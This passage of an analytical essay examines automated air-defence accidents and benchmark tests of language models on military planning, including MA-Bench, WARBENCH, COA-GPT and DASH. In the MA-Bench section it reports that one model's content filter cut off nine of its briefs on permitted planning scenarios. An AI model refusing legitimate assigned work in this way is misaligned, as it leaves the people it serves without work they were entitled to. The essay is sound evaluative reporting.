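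But such a rule would be easy to fool. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that an attacker might use an air corridor and a civil code as a disguise. He also noted that the ship's Aegis system had performed as designed, and that nobody had claimed it could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Identifying the type was "still a matter for human judgment". Even knowing the type would not have revealed the pilot's intent, since an F-14 might only have been on patrol. The accident is therefore strong evidence that judging intent was outside the system's specification.

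The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the misreadings mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway. Without the F-14 label, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, a rule had already classed the aircraft as a presumed threat for lack of information, much as Patriot's did with the silent Tornado.

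Crowe was defending an officer of his own service and argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility, so his opinion that the captain acted prudently deserves less weight than the tapes. Ding lists Vincennes among the accidents to which flaws in buying and developing software contributed, and Crowe himself recommended changes to the displays. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so somebody had to read it from a smaller display and call it out. The designers might have prevented the misreading by specifying an arrow to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

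### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the carrier group that night. The first missile destroyed an aircraft after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation.

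*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reported from the same investigation that the aircraft had appeared on the cruiser as "unknown" rather than "friendly", and that the crew mistook the first one for an anti-ship missile. The identification equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew on watch believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed.

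Malfunction is therefore part of the explanation. Navy officials told TWZ and other outlets that the software problem with identification affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident on correcting faults in Aegis. The display itself was wrong and people believed it, although investigators concluded that other information available to the captain should have stopped him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* also reported that the investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology.

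The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg (people speaking up when they see a mistake) and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention software. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes, so the human explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Readers could classify the accident as a training failure or a malfunction, depending on whether they saw only the summary or heard only the officials' remarks about Aegis.

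Neither account establishes that the specification left something out. The Navy blacked out much of the released report, so evidence of an omission could be in the redacted parts. In *Aegis Modernization Program*, its entry on the wider system for the 2025 financial year, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) judged one recent version of Aegis not operationally suitable because of low reliability and availability. Tracking exercises also revealed performance problems in Aegis and in a network through which ships share radar data. These findings concern whether the equipment works as intended. The office's assessment of how well that version performs in combat is classified.

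### How often does it happen?

Accident reports alone can't show how often a system fails, because they leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. The Defense Science Board's report on Patriot's performance in 2003 is an exception, because it covers successes as well as failures. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of those engagements were certain successes and the ninth was a probable one.

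The same war therefore gives two very different error rates. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, but two mistakes in 41,000 friendly sorties is about one in 20,000. The first rate matters to a commander deciding whether to trust a launch, and the second to a pilot deciding whether to fly. Both are imprecise because they rest on only two mistakes. If such accidents happen at random, two of them are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 170,000 sorties and one in 6,000. The risk was also higher for sorties that passed near a Patriot battery, which not all of them did.

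Successes need the same caution. A system that stops only 72 per cent of missiles has about a 5 per cent chance of stopping nine out of nine. The missiles in 2003 were also slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, which made them easier targets in some respects. The count of hits can also be uncertain. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, reviewed the long public argument in which scientists at MIT challenged the Army's own studies of how well the system had done in 1991.

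Near misses would help fill the gap, but few are fully recorded. A month before the Vincennes shootdown, the frigate USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as directed and nearly collided with another airliner. The U.S. Department of Defense knew of this because air traffic controllers in Dubai protested. The department also counted at least 1,775 commercial flights passing through one control centre in the region in a single week of July 1988. U.S. warships therefore let tens of thousands of airliners pass for each one they shot down. Most of those flights never looked threatening, however, so they reveal little about how crews handled the doubtful ones.

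Holding fire can also be a mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors. The reports on the attack made the rules of engagement for the Gulf look too strict, and the United States revised them, emphasising to captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The captain of the Vincennes was operating under the revised rules, which would look too permissive to anyone who judged them only by the reports on Flight 655.

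A single well-documented accident can disprove a general claim. The Tornado accident, for example, disproves the claim that a program which follows its specification will not target a friendly aircraft. Several accidents can reveal a recurring weakness, such as the failed identification equipment in both the Tornado and Gettysburg accidents. But accident reports cannot show whether crews without the automation would have done better, because no crew faced the same situation without it.

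### Automatic defence within narrow bounds

Navies and armies have relied for decades on some air defences that fire without a human decision on each target. Many US warships carry Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. Once the crew sets it to automatic, it finds and shoots at fast objects approaching within about a mile of the ship. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket will land and engages it only if it threatens a town or other defended place. Israeli officials have claimed success rates of about 90 per cent, which some outside analysts dispute.

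Hawley criticises Patriot but thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because people approving each shot could not keep up. The need for speed explains why armed forces want automation there, but whether it works depends on how well a few measurements separate targets from everything else.

| Task | What marks out a target | Harmless objects that look similar | Must someone judge intent? |
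|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun against a missile | Fast, close and heading for the ship | Few | No |
| Rocket defence | A predictable fall towards a defended place | Few | No |
| Patriot against ballistic missiles | A very fast, steep descent | Few | No |
| Patriot against anti-radiation missiles | A descent towards the radar | Friendly aircraft coming in to land | Seldom, but identity matters |
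| Cruiser against an unknown aircraft | Nothing reliable until late | Airliners and patrols | Yes |

In the first three tasks, the crew can decide what to do almost entirely from the track. A rocket falling on a town is dangerous whatever the person who launched it intended. As with assigning interceptors, the crew also agrees on the aim and engineers can measure hit rates in trials, so these tasks come close to meeting Simon's requirements.

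Automation can fail even on these bounded tasks. The Patriot that killed the F/A-18 pilot was performing one of them, and the false track came from interference that no classification rule could have corrected. In February 1991, a Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, set to automatic during an Iraqi missile attack, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released as a decoy. Some rounds hit the Missouri. The cloud resembled a target closely enough for the gun to fire, and the gun could not account for the friendly ship behind it.

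Crews therefore control these weapons largely by deciding when to switch them on. A captain may set the gun to automatic when missiles are likely and take it out of automatic when a helicopter is due to land. That decision depends on what the enemy may do next and what else is in the air. On the night of the Gettysburg accident, the crew was wrong about both the friendly aircraft and its own equipment.

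## Tests of current AI on planning problems with no agreed answer

Patriot and Aegis apply rules that engineers wrote years before any engagement. A language model can read an order, an intelligence report and a legal annex in ordinary prose, without needing a rule for each situation. It might therefore avoid two weaknesses of expert rule sets, which take work to extend and miss what specialists know but cannot put into words. Testing this requires grading the model's plans, which is difficult when there is no agreed answer to compare them with.

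### Four ways to grade a plan

Researchers have used four methods to grade plans like the one a language model might draft for the ship's month in the strait.

| Method | What the grader asks | What people must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric | Does the plan mention that sailing close to the patrol boats could start a clash? (and perhaps a hundred similar questions) | What a good plan must contain |
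| Simulated outcome | How many tankers get through when a computer plays out the plan? | How the opponent behaves and what counts as success |
| Expert judgment of viability | Could this plan work? | Who the experts are and how strict they should be |
| Agreement with a trusted person | Would the captain have chosen this? | Whom to trust |

Rubrics and simulations are easy to apply once they exist, so researchers can test many models on the same terms. Asking experts whether a plan could work takes less preparation, but one expert may accept a plan that another would reject. Comparing a plan with a trusted person's choice requires no theory of what makes a plan good, but without such a theory, researchers cannot detect mistakes that the person would also have made.

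### MA-Bench

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff states the problem. Researchers at two US companies, Scale AI and Data Machines, published it in October 2026. Planning experts invented ten crises and wrote a packet of ten to twelve documents for each, including orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. The packets are deliberately incomplete, and some of their figures conflict. A model has to turn a packet into a brief of no more than 3,000 words.

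In one scenario, Gulf Guardian, the US president has declared a no-fly zone off Cuba to protect civilians, after Russia and China vetoed a UN resolution. The staff must also prepare plans for regime change, which it may carry out only on a further order. A good brief should state that the two tasks conflict, because planning an invasion makes the protection of civilians look like a pretext.

The experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, between 74 and 170 for each scenario. Of these, 1,100 describe things a brief should contain. The other 157 describe mistakes it should avoid, such as stating as fact that a particular group carried out an attack when the intelligence summary calls this only an assessment. A required item is worth 9, 5 or 2 points depending on its importance, and a mistake costs 5 or 9. The score is the points earned, minus the points lost, divided by the total available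 for required items. Here is a toy brief with four required items and one possible mistake:

```
Required, worth 9      met
Required, worth 9      missed
Required, worth 5      met
Required, worth 5      met
Mistake, costs 5       made

Score = (19 - 5) / 28 = 0.5
```

Without the mistake, the score would have been 0.68. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report the plain share of items a model gets right, which counts an avoided mistake as a right answer. On this measure, the toy brief gets three of five items right, or 60 per cent. An empty page would score about 12 per cent on the whole test, because it would avoid all 157 mistakes.

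The best of the twenty models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right and scored 0.57. The weakest got 38 per cent and scored 0.30. Each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way because the test has only ten scenarios, so it cannot reliably separate closely ranked models.

The models did much better at finding facts than at drawing conclusions. These pass rates for required items pool the results of sixteen of the models:

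| Where the answer comes from | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Stated in a single document | 58.1% |
| Combined from several facts | 49.0% |
| Inferred by the planner | 33.4% |

The order was the same for every model. The models also passed 72 per cent of the items on what the orders required or prohibited, but only 31 per cent of those on what information the commander would need for later decisions. A staff that misjudges what the commander will need to know may have its scouts watching the wrong harbour when the commander has to decide.

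The distinction between stated and inferred items is less clear than it appears in the table. The need to keep civilian protection separate from regime change counts as an inferred judgment, but the packet's summary of the strategic situation includes an instruction to staff to keep them apart "in fact and in perception". A model could therefore pass that item by reading carefully. If other items are similar, the 33.4 per cent partly measures which of the packet's statements a model repeated.

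### Leaving things out

About 60 per cent of the failures on required items were omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent were statements that contradicted the packet or had no basis in it. The keyword search used to sort the failures could not classify another 28 per cent. The Gulf Guardian packet lists seven governments that might help. One of Claude Opus 5's briefs cited that paragraph three times but referred only to "willing regional partners". Nothing in the brief was false, but an officer could not have used it to decide which embassies to call.

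The test makes omissions likely, since models usually fail an item that asks whether something is present by leaving it out. The word limit makes them more likely, because an average scenario has 110 required items, which leaves about 27 words for each. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the limit, the average score rose by about 0.1, and Claude Opus 5 went from 0.51 to 0.70. The model could therefore have included some of the missing points if it had had more room. Commanders don't read briefs of unlimited length, so choosing what to leave out is part of the job, but it is a different skill from noticing the point.

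Using more computing to reason before answering helped the models very little. Five models ran at low, medium and high reasoning settings. The high setting produced between ten and a few hundred times as much reasoning as the low one, but no model's score changed by more than 0.08, and some scores fell slightly. Simon's requirement of practicable computing does not seem to be the main obstacle here, at least for models that reason in this way.

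Claude Fable 5.1 lost points because its content filter cut off all its briefs on one scenario and four of five on another. Scoring those nine briefs as written lowered its score from 0.51 to 0.43. A commander would want to know about these cutoffs, but they are weak evidence of how well the model analyses a problem.

### How far the graders agree

Four planners with formal training in joint operations graded the same sample of 190 items, nineteen for each of ten briefs. The simplest measure of their agreement would be how often two of them gave the same verdict, but graders who fail most items will often agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

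```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

The planners' kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each planner failed two-thirds of the items, any two of them would agree on about 56 per cent by chance, because (2/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 0.56, and a kappa of 0.42 would mean that they agreed on about 74 per cent. The planners split two against two on 26 of the 190 items.

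This is moderate agreement on a fairly narrow task, since the planners were deciding only whether a brief met a requirement that somebody else had written. They did not have to agree on which requirements belonged on the list, which is closer to deciding what the problem is. Each scenario has only one rubric, so nobody knows how closely a second team's rubric would match it.

An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, graded all the briefs in the main test with access to the rubric but not the packet. On the 164 sample items where the planners had a majority, it agreed with that majority 78 per cent of the time. Adding it to the panel of four planners changed kappa only from 0.42 to 0.41, so it was about as consistent with the planners as they were with one another. A judge from Google ranked the models in nearly the same order.

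The AI judge is less convincing on serious mistakes. The sample included 22 majority verdicts on mistakes in the most serious category. The planners found the mistake in 2 of these cases, while the AI judge found it in 10. Confusion may explain part of the difference, because a "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had to correct the wording of thirteen of the items before the main test. Even so, their finding that a typical brief makes about two critical mistakes is much less certain than their pass rates. If the judge flags mistakes that planners would not, the models are somewhat better than their scores suggest.

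The planners graded briefs but did not write any, because writing one takes a planning team a week or more. So nobody knows how a competent staff would score. It might get 90 per cent of the items right, or 55 per cent and leave out different things. Until a staff is tested, readers can use the 62 per cent to compare models, but not to judge whether any of them is good enough to use.

The two lead authors work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to armed forces. Its advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promotes its AI agents to the planning staffs of US commands. The company could gain from a test on which ordinary models do poorly and a system built around them might do better. But it has released the packets, rubrics and individual verdicts, so its competitors can check the results.

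### The rubric as a specification

A rubric is a formal specification of a good brief, and the experts wrote ten of them for problems with no single right answer. This is at most a limited counterexample to the claim that nobody can specify such problems, because the experts wrote a new rubric for each scenario, with an average of 126 items. The 165 items for Gulf Guardian are useless for the ship in the strait, whereas TATR's rules could rate any airfield in its database.

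The experts also based the rubrics' requirements on scenario documents that the models never saw. A staff would produce these documents, such as orders to subordinate units, only after finishing its mission analysis. The experts therefore wrote the specification after the problem had been worked out. In a real crisis, a staff would have to do that analysis before it could write a rubric, and would then have little need for a model's brief.

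The models avoid one limit of written rules, the need to write new ones for each case. They passed a third of the items that called for inference, although nobody had written them any rules about Cuba. An expert system of the 1980s would have produced nothing until its designers added such rules. The instructions did help the models with structure by naming all twelve parts of the brief, but a human staff gets the same help from doctrine.

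The test cannot detect a good idea that the experts did not have. If a model working on the strait suggested that the patrol boats might be guarding a smuggling route, and the experts had not thought of that, the suggestion would earn no points and would use up words. A model that understood the problem better than the experts could then score lower than one that understood it as they did. Graders could also read each brief for useful points outside the rubric, though they would probably agree with one another even less about those.

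### Legal checklists for real wars

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used rubrics, but for tactical decisions in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the countries' names removed. It tested nine models in January and February 2026, all older than the best models in MA-Bench. Three specialists in military law wrote the rubrics, and three AI judges applied them. One score measures how often a model's plans complied with the law of war. Another rates the tactics out of ten, based on the choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops.

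Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92 per cent of the points where the checklists tested it, and the lowest-scoring model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied at 31 per cent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation. The checklists test proportionality by comparing expected military advantage with expected civilian harm in the light of past cases, so the lawyers had to adopt some value for k, the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify, even if they never wrote it down. A model that passes has therefore matched the judgment of these lawyers, and a different panel might have drawn the line elsewhere.

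Li and colleagues also compared grading with and without a checklist, using 27 scenarios that human experts had judged. AI judges matched the experts' verdict on whether a plan was lawful in 89 per cent of cases on average with the checklist and 71 per cent without it. Without the checklist, they also wrongly judged a fifth of the lawful plans to be unlawful. This is good evidence that written criteria make machine grading more consistent, but it covers only the legal verdicts. Lawyers also wrote the checklists used for the tactical scores, and they may know less about tactics.

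The three judges in the main test were also among the nine models being tested. Two of them ranked first and second, and the third ranked highest among the open-weight models. Strong models may simply make good judges, but an outside judge would have removed the doubt about whether they favoured their own answers. MA-Bench checked its own judges for such favouritism and found almost none.

The problems in WARBENCH are also less ill-structured than the wars they are drawn from. When a war involved very large forces or lasted for years, Li and colleagues selected one local engagement with fixed limits in space and time. The models had to decide how to fight that engagement, but not whether it was worth fighting.

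Within those limits, conflicting information lowered scores much more than missing information did. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for tactics with the full scenario, 0.74 with 40 per cent of the sentences removed, and 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40 per cent of the facts. Models tended to choose one report and ignore the contradiction. In MA-Bench, newer models made the listed mistake at 44 per cent of the opportunities in the part of the brief that sets out known facts. The two tests used different scenarios, judges and rubrics, so the weakness is probably real. It matters for air defence because the captain of the Vincennes also had contradictory information about a track.

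### Plans that fight in a simulator

With simulated battles, researchers don't have to ask experts about every plan. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) used one in *COA-GPT* to test GPT-4 Turbo, a language model now several generations old. They adapted the computer game StarCraft II to represent an attack across a river, with modified game units representing tanks, infantry and helicopters. A game can supply plenty of data, which RAND found lacking in real command work. The model read the mission, a description of the terrain and some extracts from doctrine, then gave each of 16 units a single order. The game then simulated the battle.

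A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and for each retreat across a bridge. These two invented results would score the same:

| | Units across | Enemy units destroyed | Friendly units lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly attack | 10 | 12 | 8 | 140 |
| Careful attack | 8 | 8 | 2 | 140 |

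The first attack loses half the force and the second loses an eighth, but both get the same score. A commander who had to fight again the next day would probably prefer the second. The mission also included seizing an objective in the far corner of the map, but the scoring rule lists no points for doing so. The simulator therefore does not solve the criterion problem.

On average, the model's plans scored higher than those of earlier programs that had learned the scenario through thousands of simulated battles. After a person gave it two standard pieces of advice, its best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's score. The model also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because its units kept to their first orders, while the human and the other programs could react throughout the battle.

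The scripted enemy moved most of its units to fixed positions at the river crossings, where they opened fire when an attacker came within range, and its one aircraft flew a fixed patrol. A plan that works against this enemy might fail against one that abandons a bridge to set a trap. Goecks and Waytowich propose that later work give the enemy commander intentions and strategies, but the designers would then have to decide what those are.

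### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has mostly reported whether plans were viable. In its 2025 DASH experiments, companies and Air Force programmers built planning aids, and the Air Force compared the aids' plans with those of serving personnel. In the second round, the task was matching aircraft and weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense, the aids produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes.

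Major General Robert Claude described the errors in the unworkable machine plans as subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives his example, a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor. A single rule would have prevented the error, but the developers had only two weeks and did not include it.

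The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, gave a more favourable account of the same round, reporting that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Both accounts could be right, since people also produce plans that would not work. The department added that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

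The AI tools could produce solutions faster than people could check them. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, 90 of the 300 would fail, and an officer who took one minute to check each solution would need five hours per problem to find them. Raising the valid share to 90 per cent would cut the failures to 30, but the officer would still have to check all 300.

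In the third round, DASH-3, 97 per cent of the best program's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the human ones. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, told Breaking Defense that the Air Force had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under stress (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). They had one hour and about 20 pages of material to absorb beforehand, and some forgot parts of it. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

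The best program had a lot of help from its developers, who had reworked every spreadsheet in the briefing package and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. Roitblat would call this human preparation of the problem, with some justification. The test partly compared people who had to remember the material with a program whose developers had reorganised it in advance. A fairer test would give the reworked version to both sides or to neither.

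According to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the official account of the third round, the simulation could not fully include the weather, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields manually. The round was therefore a weak test of whether the programs had overcome the trouble with clouds. The account gives the percentages but does not explain what made a plan viable or who judged it. In the CADET trial, by contrast, serving officers graded the plans without knowing whether a person or a program had written them.

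First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told DVIDS that some of the programs' outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a useful starting point. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. In his team's model of planning, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps. The Air Force supplied the commander's intent, so the experiment did not test whether a program could work out what that intent should be.

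Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force psychologist who works on the experiments, says in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that the programs are "not perfect" but let people consider more options faster. She expects people and machines together to outperform either alone, and later rounds have moved towards having them work together. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week event that brought together tools from the earlier rounds. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* covers a round in which a mixed crew of Air Force and Space Force personnel used competing companies' programs in one system, and researchers measured the crew's workload.

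### Agreement with a trusted person

DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, deals with decisions where experienced people disagree and nobody can establish a right answer. It began with battlefield triage, in which a medic with several casualties has to decide whom to treat first. Researchers ask whether a program decides as a trusted person would, rather than whether it decides correctly.

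Researchers first measure a person's decision-maker attributes, the tendencies that affect difficult choices, such as willingness to take risks. They then calculate an alignment score, which measures how closely a program's tendencies match that person's. Finally, they test whether people would delegate decisions to the program. DARPA planned to show triage professionals a set of decisions without revealing whether a person or a program had made them, and to ask which decision-maker they would trust with the job. The alignment score is useful to DARPA only if it predicts the professionals' answers.

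A simple version of the score is 1 minus the average difference between the two sets of attributes. Suppose a medic's caution about risk measures 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and her attachment to standard procedure measures 0.3:

```
                 Caution    Procedure    Alignment with the medic
Medic              0.8         0.3
Program A          0.7         0.4        1 - (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.9
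Program B          0.2         0.9        1 - (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4
```

If the method works, people who trust the medic should be readier to delegate to program A.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu et al., 2024), a paper from the first phase, tested whether researchers could steer a program in this way. It used 62 triage scenarios and six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (whether a casualty's own conduct should affect the order of treatment). The researchers described the desired attribute in the instructions to a language model and checked whether its choices changed to match. The instructions could steer the models without any retraining, and combining several answers to the same question improved the match. The models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, were weak by the standards of late 2026, so steering today's models is probably easier. The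 experiment measured agreement with labels that people had attached to the answers. It did not test whether medics would delegate to the models or whether more casualties would survive.

Even in a simple case, a program can agree with an expert more often than another program does and still be right less often. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a trusted medic chooses which of two casualties to treat first, and doctors later establish that she was right in 80. A program that agreed with her in 90 cases could have been right in as few as 70 or as many as 90, depending on which cases they differed on. A program that was right every time would have agreed with her in only 80, so ranking the two programs by agreement would favour the worse one.

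Supporters of the programme can reply that it is meant for choices where doctors could never establish this. If two casualties have equal chances and one is a child, no later evidence will show which of them the medic should have treated first. The same is true of w, the number of seizures that the captain in the strait considers as bad as one closure. The captain has the authority to set w, so a program that advises him should use his figure, and for that purpose he needs its judgement to resemble his own.

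Most decisions combine values with beliefs about facts, and a choice alone does not reveal which of them produced it. Suppose two captains keep their ships away from the tankers, and both believe that the far shore carries a 2 per cent risk of a clash. The first thinks that staying close carries a 10 per cent risk and sets w at 30, above the break-even point of 25. The second thinks the risk is 6 per cent and sets w at 60, above the break-even point of 50. A program that copied their choice would look perfectly aligned with both. If good intelligence then showed that the risk of staying close was 6 per cent, the first captain ought to move closer and the second should stay where he is. A program that had copied only the choice would have no basis for deciding which to advise.

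Researchers can reduce this problem by telling everyone the same facts and probabilities before they choose, so that the remaining differences come mainly from values. They can also score factual judgments separately when the answer later becomes known. The programme's second phase, on cybersecurity, may offer more chances to do this. An administrator who disconnects a server over a suspected intrusion will often find out whether there was one, although how much disruption was worth accepting remains a question of values.

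The choice of the trusted person also matters. The casualties have an interest in it, but nobody asks them whom they trust. A medic's colleagues may trust her because she is skilled, confident or lucky, and Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to skill. Delegation tests have the same weakness, because they measure whether people trust a system without testing whether that trust is justified. In early 2003, most Patriot crews would probably have delegated to the automatic mode, since the Army had trained them to rely on it.
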